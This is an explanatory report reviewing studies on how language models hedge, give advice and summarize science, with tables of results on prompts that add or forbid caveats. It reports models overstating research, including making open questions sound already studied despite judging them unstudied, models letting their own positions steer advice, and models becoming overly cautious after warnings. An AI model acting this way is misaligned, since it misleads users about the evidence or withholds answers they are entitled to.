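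Still, a sensible human adviser might also want a stronger argument for changing an existing policy, since somebody presumably had reasons for adopting it and repealing it takes effort. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) removed both reasons by specifying in its prompts that chance had decided which option was labelled "existing" and that switching was free. Several of the status-quo effects were then small in tests on models that included gpt-oss, though the researchers warn that this doesn't prove there was no effect. Part of the preference that the Waterloo team found may therefore be a reasonable inference from the fact that a policy exists.

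A habit of answering "no" could also produce the turbine result, since "no" to introducing the pause and "no" to repealing it both favor the status quo. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models had a systematic yes-or-no bias that people didn't share, and preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. The University of Waterloo describes the question as whether to proceed with the plan. If that was the question in both versions, a habit of saying "no" would lower approval of both old and new plans and couldn't explain the difference between them.

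Wynes and colleagues found no strong sign of status quo bias in recipes, 40% of which were vegetarian or vegan, or in home heating, where the chatbots suggested heat pumps 21% of the time. With cars, the chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric vehicle to a user whose old car was electric, though the researchers call this result tentative. A driver replacing an electric car may well have a charger at home, so here too the apparent bias could partly be good advice.

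Models may also favor their own positions when they give advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compared how models respond when users ask them to argue for a side, pose a hypothetical question, or want help with a real decision. It found that when asked to argue for a side, every model complied almost completely, whatever its usual position. When giving advice, the models followed the user's stated preference less than they did with hypothetical questions, but their own positions influenced their answers just as much. The researchers suspect that the higher stakes of a real decision explain the difference.

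### What a better default might look like

AI developers describe how they want their models to behave in documents called constitutions or model specs. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, contains draft text on advice for such a document. The draft is an outside proposal, not any developer's policy. Its author spent a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions very tentative.

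The draft puts little weight on hedging. If a user wants a recommendation, the model should give one, after asking questions if it needs more context. When a decision is unusually consequential, the model should also consider how the user is making it, for example whether they are deciding too quickly, without advice from others, or between two options when there are more. For the woman with the start-up offer, a model following this draft might ask about her savings and whether she could negotiate the salary, then make a clear recommendation.

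The author tried four scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and thought the models often went straight into detailed analysis without the context to make it useful. In one scenario, an executive at an AI company had to divide computing power among competing teams before a meeting. The author found the answers "overly opinionated" and wanted the models to ask first whether a meeting full of lobbying was a good way to decide. The models did better with a bank's product manager who felt restless at work, although the author still wanted them to ask more about why. Four scenarios judged by one person can't show how common this behavior is, but the complaint resembles what Yuan and colleagues found in their larger set of answers.

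A user with a simple request may be annoyed if a model questions her whole approach. The draft therefore suggests challenging the user's framing only if she would be grateful for it, now or in hindsight, and doing so more readily when the stakes are high. It also says models should state disagreement plainly and then, within safety limits, help anyway, since the decision belongs to the user. This kind of caution differs from adding more caveats, because an answer could meet the draft's standard without any hedging.

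### How advice affects the reader's own doubt

A firm default matters more if people stop doubting once they see an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments testing this with 3,132 participants. Each participant faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

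The table shows how often participants declined to answer. In the experiments with money at stake, some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

| Experiment | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: prewritten wrong advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
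| 2: advice on request, plus confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Participants with access to AI hardly ever declined, whether they had to request the advice or saw it automatically. They were also more confident and less often right. In experiment 2, with no money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. With money at stake, participants asked for advice less often and got more answers right when they had access to it, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

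Accuracy fell partly because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on most of the same questions, though all three failed on the hardest one. With a more reliable adviser, answering more often could be sensible. But the participants had no good way to tell that this adviser was unreliable, and most didn't treat their own ignorance as a reason not to answer.

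Marcoccia and colleagues compared advice with no advice, so their results don't show whether more people would have said "I don't know" if the model had hedged with "probably" or "I'm not sure."

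## When instructions to hedge work, and where the hedges land

A developer who worries that users will trust an answer too much can tell the model to hedge. In most experiments that tried this, the models hedged more, sometimes much more. There is much less evidence that they added the hedges to the claims that needed them.

### Inviting caveats and forbidding them

The clearest increase in hedging comes from *Demands Are All You Need*, a February 2026 experiment with three small, inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). It used 50 opinion questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work, and 50 factual ones, such as who wrote *Hamlet*. Each model answered every question three times, once as written, once with the invitation to share caveats, and once with "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini then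 scored all 900 answers from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (avoids commitment).

| Average hedging score | Invited to add caveats | Question alone | Told to give a straight answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, all questions | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all questions | 1.99 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all questions | 1.53 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

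These effects are large for a sentence or two of prompt. On opinion questions, the gap between the invitation and the demand was 2.67 standard deviations. All three models hedged more when they received the invitation, even though it only permitted them to hedge.

Claude Haiku had the highest average over the whole experiment because the invitation more than doubled its score. With the question alone, it was within 0.1 of the other two models, so the table doesn't quite support the paper's description of it as the most cautious model by default.

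One set of sample answers illustrates the scores. When asked for the best programming language for beginners, a model recommended Python in all three versions, but the prompts changed how decisive the answer was. After the demand, it called Python the best language outright. With the question alone, it said Python was "often considered" the best. After the invitation, it began by saying that the choice often depends on the person's goals, then recommended Python and mentioned JavaScript as another good option.

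The demand for a straight answer occasionally failed. Gemini sometimes acknowledged the instruction and explained why it wouldn't comply. Claude Haiku, asked whether eating meat is ethical, answered flatly that it isn't and then took this back: "You asked for no qualifiers, so I removed them. But that was misleading." This was the only one of the 900 answers in which a model criticized its own compliance.

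The paper attributes much of the effect to tone. It reports that these wordings worked at least as well as an earlier version of the prompts that explicitly told the models not to hedge. If so, a brusque tone can work as well as an explicit rule. But the paper gives no figures for the earlier version, and "no maybes, no qualifiers" is very close to a ban on hedging. The invitation also mentioned caveats by name. The prompts therefore differed in content as well as politeness, as the paper acknowledges, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

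It has other limits. Each model answered each version of a question only once. A human rater who checked 100 of the answers gave the same score as the judge, GPT-4o-mini, for 67% of them and a score within one point for 92%. Random disagreement mostly averages out over the 150 answers behind each opinion score, so the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. But a consistent bias in the judge would not average out, and a third of the answers it scored were its own.

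### Telling agents to report conflicts

Larger models can respond even more strongly. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. They added the same six-sentence paragraph to the system prompts of five agents, instructing each to consider, before answering, whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, and to name any remaining conflict or doubt. One sentence read, "Expressing uncertainty honestly is not a failure here; silently resolving a genuine conflict is." Each agent still had to give a final answer.

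Sun and colleagues picked questions on which the agent's underlying model, working without tools, had given a wrong answer and stood by it. During the task, the agent was therefore likely to find evidence against that answer. The researchers then measured how often the agent, when its final answer was wrong, told the user about a specific uncertainty. They instructed the judge model to give no credit for generic lines such as "please verify". The agent had to do something like name two sources that disagreed, so it couldn't raise its score by adding "perhaps".

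The table shows results for three of the agents on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require information from many documents.

| Agent's underlying model | Wrong answers that reported a specific uncertainty: default | With the added paragraph | Accuracy: default | With the added paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
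| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |

GPT-5 went from almost never reporting a conflict to reporting one in most of its wrong answers. This is probably the strongest evidence that a prompt can produce useful hedging, because the judge gave credit only for caveats that had some content.

The effect was much less consistent elsewhere. A fourth agent, which used the small model Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, stayed at 38.8% on MoNaCo. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, GPT-5 gained 28 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose only from 0% to 3.9%. The Claude agent's low score is odd because, by default, it scored 90 out of 100 at noticing conflicts while it worked. It had found reasons for a caveat but almost never included one in its final answer, even with the added paragraph.

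Accuracy on MoNaCo fell for all five agents. Across all three question sets, accuracy fell in nine of the 15 combinations of agent and question set, rose in five and stayed the same in one. Some of these changes rest on very few questions. For instance, the Claude agent's drop from 81.8% to 63.6% on one set was a drop from nine correct answers to seven, out of 11. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between default and prompted runs were statistically significant.

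On MoNaCo, at least, the loss extended beyond questions where the model had started with a confident wrong answer. GPT-5's accuracy on the comparison questions, where it had started out either right or without a firm answer, fell from 50.2% to 37.3%. The paragraph may have changed how the agents worked as well as how they wrote, since an agent that has to look for a different conclusion before it answers may abandon a correct one. The automatic scoring may also have given less credit to answers that listed alternatives. The study doesn't test either explanation.

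A more important gap for the question of where hedges land is that the study reports this measure only for wrong answers. The figures in the table would be the same if the agents had begun to report conflicts just as often in their right answers.

### Caveats on answers that don't need them

Hedges on right answers matter because people discount hedged statements. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted messages from an AI partner. In one condition, the researchers hedged exactly the wrong messages. Acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct messages barely changed.

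In another condition, the system hedged according to a measure of its own uncertainty, and 69% of the messages it hedged were wrong. When it hedged a correct message, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. The differences in this condition weren't statistically significant overall, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Still, it suggests that hedging can reduce trust in a correct answer about as much as in a wrong one.

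The invitation in *Demands Are All You Need* seems to have produced a fair number of misplaced hedges. It raised the average score by 0.79 on opinion questions and by 0.74 on factual ones. If the models had hedged in proportion to how uncertain the answer was, the increase on factual questions should have been much smaller, because most of them had simple, well-known answers. For example, one model gave the boiling point of water and correctly added that it can change with atmospheric pressure, even though the question had specified sea level.

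Some of these hedges were useful. Every model scored a 3 on "How many continents are there?", among the highest scores on factual questions, and different countries teach different numbers. The experiment didn't measure the models' intrinsic confidence or check whether their answers were correct, so it can't show what share of the added hedges were useful.

### How well hedges mark errors by default

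Measuring any gain from an instruction requires a baseline of what models do without one, and *Wrong with Confidence* provides a recent one. It tested five open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B) on 142 factual questions. Two people, rather than a judge model, scored the answers.

The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was some evidence that an answer was wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

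But hedges were too rare to help much, since only about one answer in six had one. The researchers used a measure called AUROC to summarize how well hedging identified wrong answers. Given one wrong answer and one right answer chosen at random, a person judging by the wording alone, and flipping a coin for ties, would identify the wrong one 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

Each model also received a version of every question with a crucial detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of these cases and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Yet the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated what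 they had assumed or noted that something was missing in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

Two details of the study probably make the models look more overconfident than they were. First, the raters counted an answer as hedged only if it used wording such as "I think" or "might". They put "likely" in a middle category with plain statements, so some of the 75.3% were hedged by this report's definition. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic wording such as "definitely". Second, the system prompt included an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" but no explicit request for caution. Asking for a concise answer may discourage caveats.

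### "If you are uncertain"

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to hedge only when it is unsure. Yona and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an instruction that began "If you are uncertain about your answer to the question", followed by a request for a full answer of at most one sentence.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three sizes of Gemini on factual questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and from real user queries. Without an instruction to hedge, the models never expressed uncertainty, even though they often gave different answers when asked the same question again. Another version of the instruction added four worked examples, two with a confident answer and two with a hedged one.

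The table gives faithfulness on PopQA, meaning how closely the firmness of each answer matched the model's intrinsic confidence. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5.

| Model | No instruction | Told to hedge if uncertain | Same instruction with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
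| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Only two results exceed 0.6. The examples that helped GPT-4 Turbo eliminated Gemini Ultra's gain. On the real user queries, no model scored above 0.59 with either version. Even 0.70 is not very impressive, because a model that worded every answer with the same moderate firmness would score 0.75.

The models had started to hedge, but their decisiveness correlated only weakly with their confidence. They hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated others flatly even though they kept changing them.

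The instruction also changed the content of some answers, not just their wording. When asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, a model first named Harold Pinter without any hedge. With the instruction and examples, it said the writer was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam. Other answers only gained a phrase, such as "As of my last update" in an answer about Mexico's World Cup record. That phrase indicates that the model's information might be out of date, but not how sure the model is.

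The researchers also told the models to give a less specific answer when they were unsure of the details. This produced no hedges, and faithfulness stayed between 0.51 and 0.54.

### What newer tests show

The models in that study are now old, but Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, judge that language models are still poor at conveying their uncertainty faithfully. They also explain why simply hedging more wouldn't fix this. If a model claims to be 60% sure of every answer and is right 60% of the time, its confidence is correct on average but doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

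These scores may, however, understate how informative the hedges are, because they assume that hedges mean what people take them to mean. A model might use "perhaps" with answers it gives very consistently and "probably" with answers that vary more. A reader who learned this pattern could still use the hedges to judge how consistent the model's answers are.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked for such a code in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. For each phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it. They did the same for sentences with no hedge.

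These averages were mostly close together, whereas they would be far apart if a model had a useful code. Liu and Cohan measured the spread by dividing the standard deviation of the averages by their mean, and got 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean for GPT-5's phrases were 0.8, for example, a typical phrase's average would be about 0.13 away from it. The models' confidence in individual answers varied much more, generally from 0 to 1, so there was plenty of variation for the hedges to reflect.

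The level of confidence a phrase signaled also varied by task. For GPT-5, estimating confidence from a phrase's average on the same kind of question gave a typical error of 0.11. Using the average from a different set of questions raised it to 0.26.

Most models put their phrases in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between the orders on different question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The small model Qwen3-1.7B was an exception and stayed at 0.78. For most of these models, then, a reader can learn something from the presence of a hedge but little more from its wording.

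In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested open models that reason at length before answering, such as QwQ-32B. They scored each step of the written reasoning instead of the final answer. Telling the models to express their own confidence or uncertainty as they reasoned left faithfulness about the same on all three confidence measures, even though such models have more opportunity to notice their doubts. A more elaborate prompt that had helped ordinary models didn't raise faithfulness either. Accuracy improved somewhat, unlike in the agent study.

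Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length, which wrote with more hesitation and self-correction. On graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's decisiveness dropped from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence on one internal measure rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The change came from training rather than a prompt, but it shows that a model's writing can become much more tentative without a drop in its measured confidence.

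### Which requests have raised hedging

The next table sorts the requests by what they told the model to do.

| Request | Tasks | Effect on hedging | Match with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share caveats if you like | Opinion and simple factual questions | Clear increase on both | Not measured, but the increase was almost as large on factual questions |
| Name any conflict that remains | Research tasks with tools | Large increase on one question set, mixed on others | Measured only on wrong answers |
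| Hedge if you are uncertain | Short factual questions | Small increase | Weak |
| Give a straight answer | Opinion and simple factual questions | Large decrease | Not measured |

Instructions to mention specific content, such as caveats or conflicting sources, increased hedging more than the instruction to hedge if uncertain, which left models to judge their own uncertainty. This is consistent with models being better at producing a type of content than at reporting how sure they are. The pattern is tentative because the studies used different models, tasks and measures. The instruction to hedge if uncertain should also have less effect when a model is sure of most of its answers.

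None of these experiments tested the kind of advice the woman with the start-up offer wanted. The closest results, from the opinion questions, suggest that she would get more caveats if she invited them, but she couldn't assume that a "might" about the shares reflected more doubt than a "roughly" about the pay.

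## When a call for caution makes answers more sweeping

Most of the prompts in the experiments so far made models hedge more, though often on claims that didn't need it. But a few researchers have reported that a prompt meant to make a model careful seemed to make it less careful.

A bad result counts as a reversal only if the call for caution makes the answers firmer or broader than they were without it. If a model answers a question correctly, but replies that nobody can know once it is warned about the evidence, its answer has got worse by becoming too cautious. A report that a prompt "backfired" could mean either a reversal or too much caution.

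### Summaries that claimed more than their sources

The best evidence for a reversal comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. The texts were 200 abstracts, half of them from leading medical journals, and 100 full medical articles. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024. The researchers tested the six newer ones, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in March 2025.

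A text counted as "generalized" if its account of the results contained at least one of three kinds of broad claim. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of claim | Restricted wording | Generalized wording |
|---|---|---|
| Generic (a whole category, with no quantity) | "60% of the patients slept better" | "Patients sleep better on this drug" |
| Present tense | "The drug improved sleep" | "The drug improves sleep" |
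| Advice | "The drug improved sleep" | "Doctors should prescribe the drug" |

Turning a result into advice matters most for recommendations, because the summary then tells people what to do when the source only reported a finding. In one case from the study, an abstract said its findings supported the Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for them.

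Every model received a plain request for a summary. Some also received two other versions, one telling them to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one telling them not to introduce any inaccuracies. The accuracy request multiplied the odds of a generalized summary by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26, p = 0.020). The interval is wide, and the p-value only just met the cut-off of 0.025, which the researchers had made stricter because they were running several analyses.

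In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters says the models are "nearly twice as likely" to overgeneralize after the accuracy request. That figure is an odds ratio of 1.9, which means the probability rises by less than the quote suggests. If half of the summaries were generalized to begin with, the share would rise to about 66%.

The results also varied widely by model. This table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves.

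| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

When asked for accuracy, DeepSeek generalized in nearly twice as many summaries, while Claude did so in fewer. Across the six models, the request added 71 generalized summaries, 41 of them from DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek, the share of summaries that generalized rises only from 54% to 60%. GPT-4o's increase of 15 points is also sizeable, but changes of four to seven points, like those for GPT-4 Turbo, Llama and Claude, may be chance, because each model summarized each abstract only once. Asking for accuracy therefore backfired with DeepSeek in March 2025 and probably with GPT-4o, but the evidence that it backfires with language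 models in general is much weaker.

The step-by-step column gives another reason for doubt. That prompt had no significant effect overall, partly because Llama's figure fell, but it raised DeepSeek's count by 22 and GPT-4o's by 10. A more elaborate prompt may push these two models toward broader claims, whether or not it mentions accuracy. Summary length is one possible explanation. A single broad claim is enough to make a summary "generalized", so longer summaries have more chances to contain one, and the statistical analysis didn't adjust for length.

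Peters and Chin-Yee offer a different explanation, which they note is untested. People who try not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Similarly, a prompt that mentions inaccuracies might make a model more likely to produce them. This doesn't explain why the step-by-step prompt, which contained no prohibition, moved DeepSeek and GPT-4o in the same direction. Comparing "do not introduce any inaccuracies" with "be accurate" would be an easy way to test the explanation.

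### What the scoring counts

These results matter less if the broader claims were no worse, and Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study can't settle whether they were. The study scores summaries against abstracts, which are among the most cautious parts of a paper. Scientists routinely make broader claims in their discussion sections than the ones that counted against the models. Readers also expect a summary to interpret a little. On this view, the study measures how closely a summary keeps to the wording of its source and doesn't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

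Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They write that broad claims can be justified and that they didn't check whether the claims in the original texts were. The university's press release was less careful and called the generalized summaries "inaccurate conclusions".

The researchers' own breakdown for the four older models gives Grawitch's argument some support. For every model and prompt, the number of summaries that introduced a broad claim where the abstract had none equals the number that switched from the past tense to the present. This is unsurprising, because generics are in the present tense by definition and advice nearly always is. In practice, the headline score for these models measures whether the summary put any result in the present tense.

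In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) later surveyed readers to test how much they care about that difference. They showed research conclusions to 432 people, 240 of them with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 100 responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a plain generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "the study suggests that". Participants used a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people, to rate how widely each conclusion applied.

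Compared with the plain generic, the past tense lowered this rating by 0.36 points and a hedge lowered it by 0.30. Tense changes how broad a claim seems, but not by much. The small effect of hedging complicates the findings of the 2025 study, whose broad claims often contained such hedges. If a summary turns "the drug reduced pain" into "the study suggests that the drug reduces pain", the 2025 study's scoring counts this as a generalization, but the survey implies that readers would see almost no change in scope.

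A reasonable reply to Grawitch is that a summary doesn't have to broaden its source. Human experts had summarized the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly more likely to contain broad claims than the articles were, while the models' summaries were. However, experts writing for doctors have more reason than most writers to be careful.

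The criticism of the baseline also applies less to the comparison between prompts. DeepSeek summarized the same abstracts under the same scoring rules with and without the accuracy request, and the number of generalized summaries rose from 46 without it to 87 with it. Even if all the broad claims were defensible, the request moved the summaries away from their sources' wording, which is probably the opposite of what someone asking for accuracy wants.

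The request's effect on advice is less clear, because the breakdown covers only two of the models that received it. With the plain request, GPT-3.5 Turbo added advice to 3 of 200 summaries and GPT-4 Turbo added it to 5. With the accuracy request, these figures rose to 7 and 10. The two models also left out the source's advice in 11 summaries with the plain request and 13 with the accuracy request. The increases fit a reversal, but the numbers are too small to rely on.

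### Is a request for accuracy a request for caution?

The most serious objection to calling this a reversal is that the models were told to avoid inaccuracies, not to be tentative, and "the drug improves sleep" is accurate if the drug does improve sleep.

Still, Peters and Chin-Yee had expected the request to keep summaries closer to their sources. In that sense it was a call for caution, and for DeepSeek at least, it made answers more sweeping than no instruction did. This reversal was in the scope of the claims. The researchers didn't score how firm the claims sounded, so the result isn't evidence that the request made the models more decisive. It also doesn't show what "be tentative" would have done.

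### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the accuracy experiment on models from 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the 2025 paper as the text, and the same kinds of generalization "did not reliably appear". As Grawitch says, this was an informal test on a single article, so it is little more than a reason to want a proper replication.

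Newer models still overstate research in other ways. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 questions taken from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Its other answers either made open questions sound partly studied or overstated what related papers had established. All six leading systems had a gap between how often they judged questions unstudied and how often they said so, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. In a comparison of 22 models given identical papers, the more capable models judged more accurately but had larger gaps.

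The models had this problem only when saying that something is unknown. When Zyskind gave them papers that did answer a question, they correctly said so in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers. They also recognized most of their overstatements when they checked the papers separately, so lack of knowledge can't be the main cause.

The survey found a related preference for unhedged wording in ChatGPT-5. Peters and colleagues asked people and models which wording would best report a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Among people, 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" and 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 picked the unhedged version 52% of the time, and one of its explanations was that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek, the model with the largest reversal in the earlier study, mostly agreed with the people.

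Neither study compared answers with and without a call for caution. The studies show that some recent models still tend to write more firmly than the evidence or most readers would support, but not whether asking the models to be careful would help, do nothing or make things worse.

### A warning that produced too much caution

A second reported backfire, which concerns p-values, looks quite different once the lost answers are traced. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 represent almost the same evidence, but by convention researchers call a result "statistically significant" only when its p-value is below 0.05, and many then treat results on either side of that line as opposites. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* explains that even p-values of 0.005 in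 one study and 0.19 in a repeat of it are entirely compatible.

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether twelve models made this mistake and whether a warning would stop them. The warning came from a 2016 statement by the American Statistical Association. One version of the prompt quoted all six of the statement's principles, and another quoted only the most relevant one, which warns against basing a conclusion or a decision "only" on which side of a threshold the p-value falls. Both versions presented the text as something it "might be helpful to bear in mind" rather than as a command. They ran each version 100 times per model and p-value in August and September 2024.

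One question asked for a prediction. In a trial, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. Is a new patient more likely to recover on Drug A, less likely, equally likely, or can this not be determined? McShane and colleagues argue that "more likely" is the best answer at every p-value. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is

1 − p/2

which gives 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051. Nothing important happens between the two.

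The table shows how many times out of 100 the models chose "more likely" at p = 0.051. It leaves out seven models that never chose it more than four times, with or without a warning.

| Model | No warning | All six principles | Threshold principle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93 | 43 | 90 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 23 | 4 | 17 |

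The warning clearly made GPT-4o Mini's answers worse. Before the warning, the model correctly treated 0.051 and 0.049 alike. After being told not to rely on thresholds, it chose "more likely" every time at 0.049 but only 13 times at 0.051, so its answers now followed the conventional 0.05 threshold.

But the call for caution made GPT-4o Mini too cautious, not more decisive. McShane and colleagues list every model that answered "less likely" or "equally likely" to this question, and GPT-4o Mini isn't among them, so all of its lost answers went to "cannot be determined". The same is true of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and of nearly all the answers that Claude 3 Haiku lost. Gemini 1.0 Pro, however, sometimes chose the wrong direction or called the drugs equal.

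The effect was most extreme in Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the threshold principle, it never chose "more likely" at any of the five p-values in the main table, not even at 0.01, where it had done so 100 times out of 100 without the principle. The researchers call this inexplicable. The model may have taken the principle to mean that a p-value can never support a conclusion, which would be a bad interpretation but a cautious one.

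### The same warning and a recommendation

Another question in the experiment, closer to advice, described the same trial and asked whether the model would tell doctors to prescribe Drug A, Drug B, or that there was no difference between them. This time the warning barely changed the answers. At the five main p-values, the largest change for any of the twelve models was 11 answers in 100, when GPT-4o recommended Drug A 36 times without the warning and 47 times with it at p = 0.101. GPT-4o Mini recommended Drug A every time, with or without the warning.

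With the threshold principle at p = 0.051, GPT-4o Mini replied 87 times out of 100 that nobody could determine which drug a patient would do better on, yet in separate runs it recommended Drug A 100 times out of 100. These answers can be reconciled, because a doctor has to prescribe something and Drug A did better in the only trial there is. But a developer who saw the model's new caution about the evidence would be wrong to expect any of that caution in its recommendation.

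The list of answers may have hidden an effect because this question had no "cannot be determined" option. "No difference" is a claim about the drugs, not an expression of doubt. In free text, the models might have added caveats or asked for more evidence, but the experiment couldn't record that.

A third question shows that a warning can lead a model to answer wrongly even when no caution is needed. The model had to say which of two groups of patients lived longer on average, given averages of 8.2 and 7.5 months. The p-value is irrelevant to which number is larger. Yet at p = 0.051, Gemini 1.5 Pro's correct answers fell from 100 to 11 with all six principles and to 0 with the threshold principle alone.

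Some of the wrong answers to this question were plainly false. Across all prompts and p-values, Gemini 1.5 Pro claimed 770 times in 3,000 that the groups were "no different". The article doesn't break this total down by prompt, so it's unclear whether the warning made this answer more common. Even if it did, "no different" is about as decisive as the correct answer, so this would be a new error and not a reversal.

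The fall happened only when the answer options left out one phrase. When each option began "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", Gemini 1.5 Pro was right every time at p = 0.051, with or without the principles. At the same p-value, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0 correct answers to 100 when the phrase was included. Stating exactly which claim was at issue helped far more than a general principle about how to treat evidence.

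### When the warning helped

McShane and colleagues suspect that the principles misdirected the models' attention to p-values and thresholds by discussing them. The word "only" in the threshold principle may have added to this effect. They acknowledge that they can't confirm this explanation.

The researchers also tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025 that reasons at length before it answers, and its results don't fit this explanation well. The table shows how often it gave the answer they consider best.

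| Question | p-value | No warning | All six principles | Threshold principle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which average was higher (with the limiting phrase) | 0.101 | 15 | 61 | 72 |
| Which average was higher (without it) | 0.101 | 0 | 12 | 34 |
| Prediction | 0.051 | 0 | 1 | 37 |
| Which drug to recommend | 0.051 | 18 | 23 | 19 |

The warning helped o3-mini a lot with the averages and somewhat with the prediction, but made almost no difference to the recommendation. o3-mini did poorly compared with most of OpenAI's older models, as the researchers emphasize, but this improvement deserves attention too. The principle mentioned thresholds for o3-mini, as it did for the other models, and o3-mini relied on them less.

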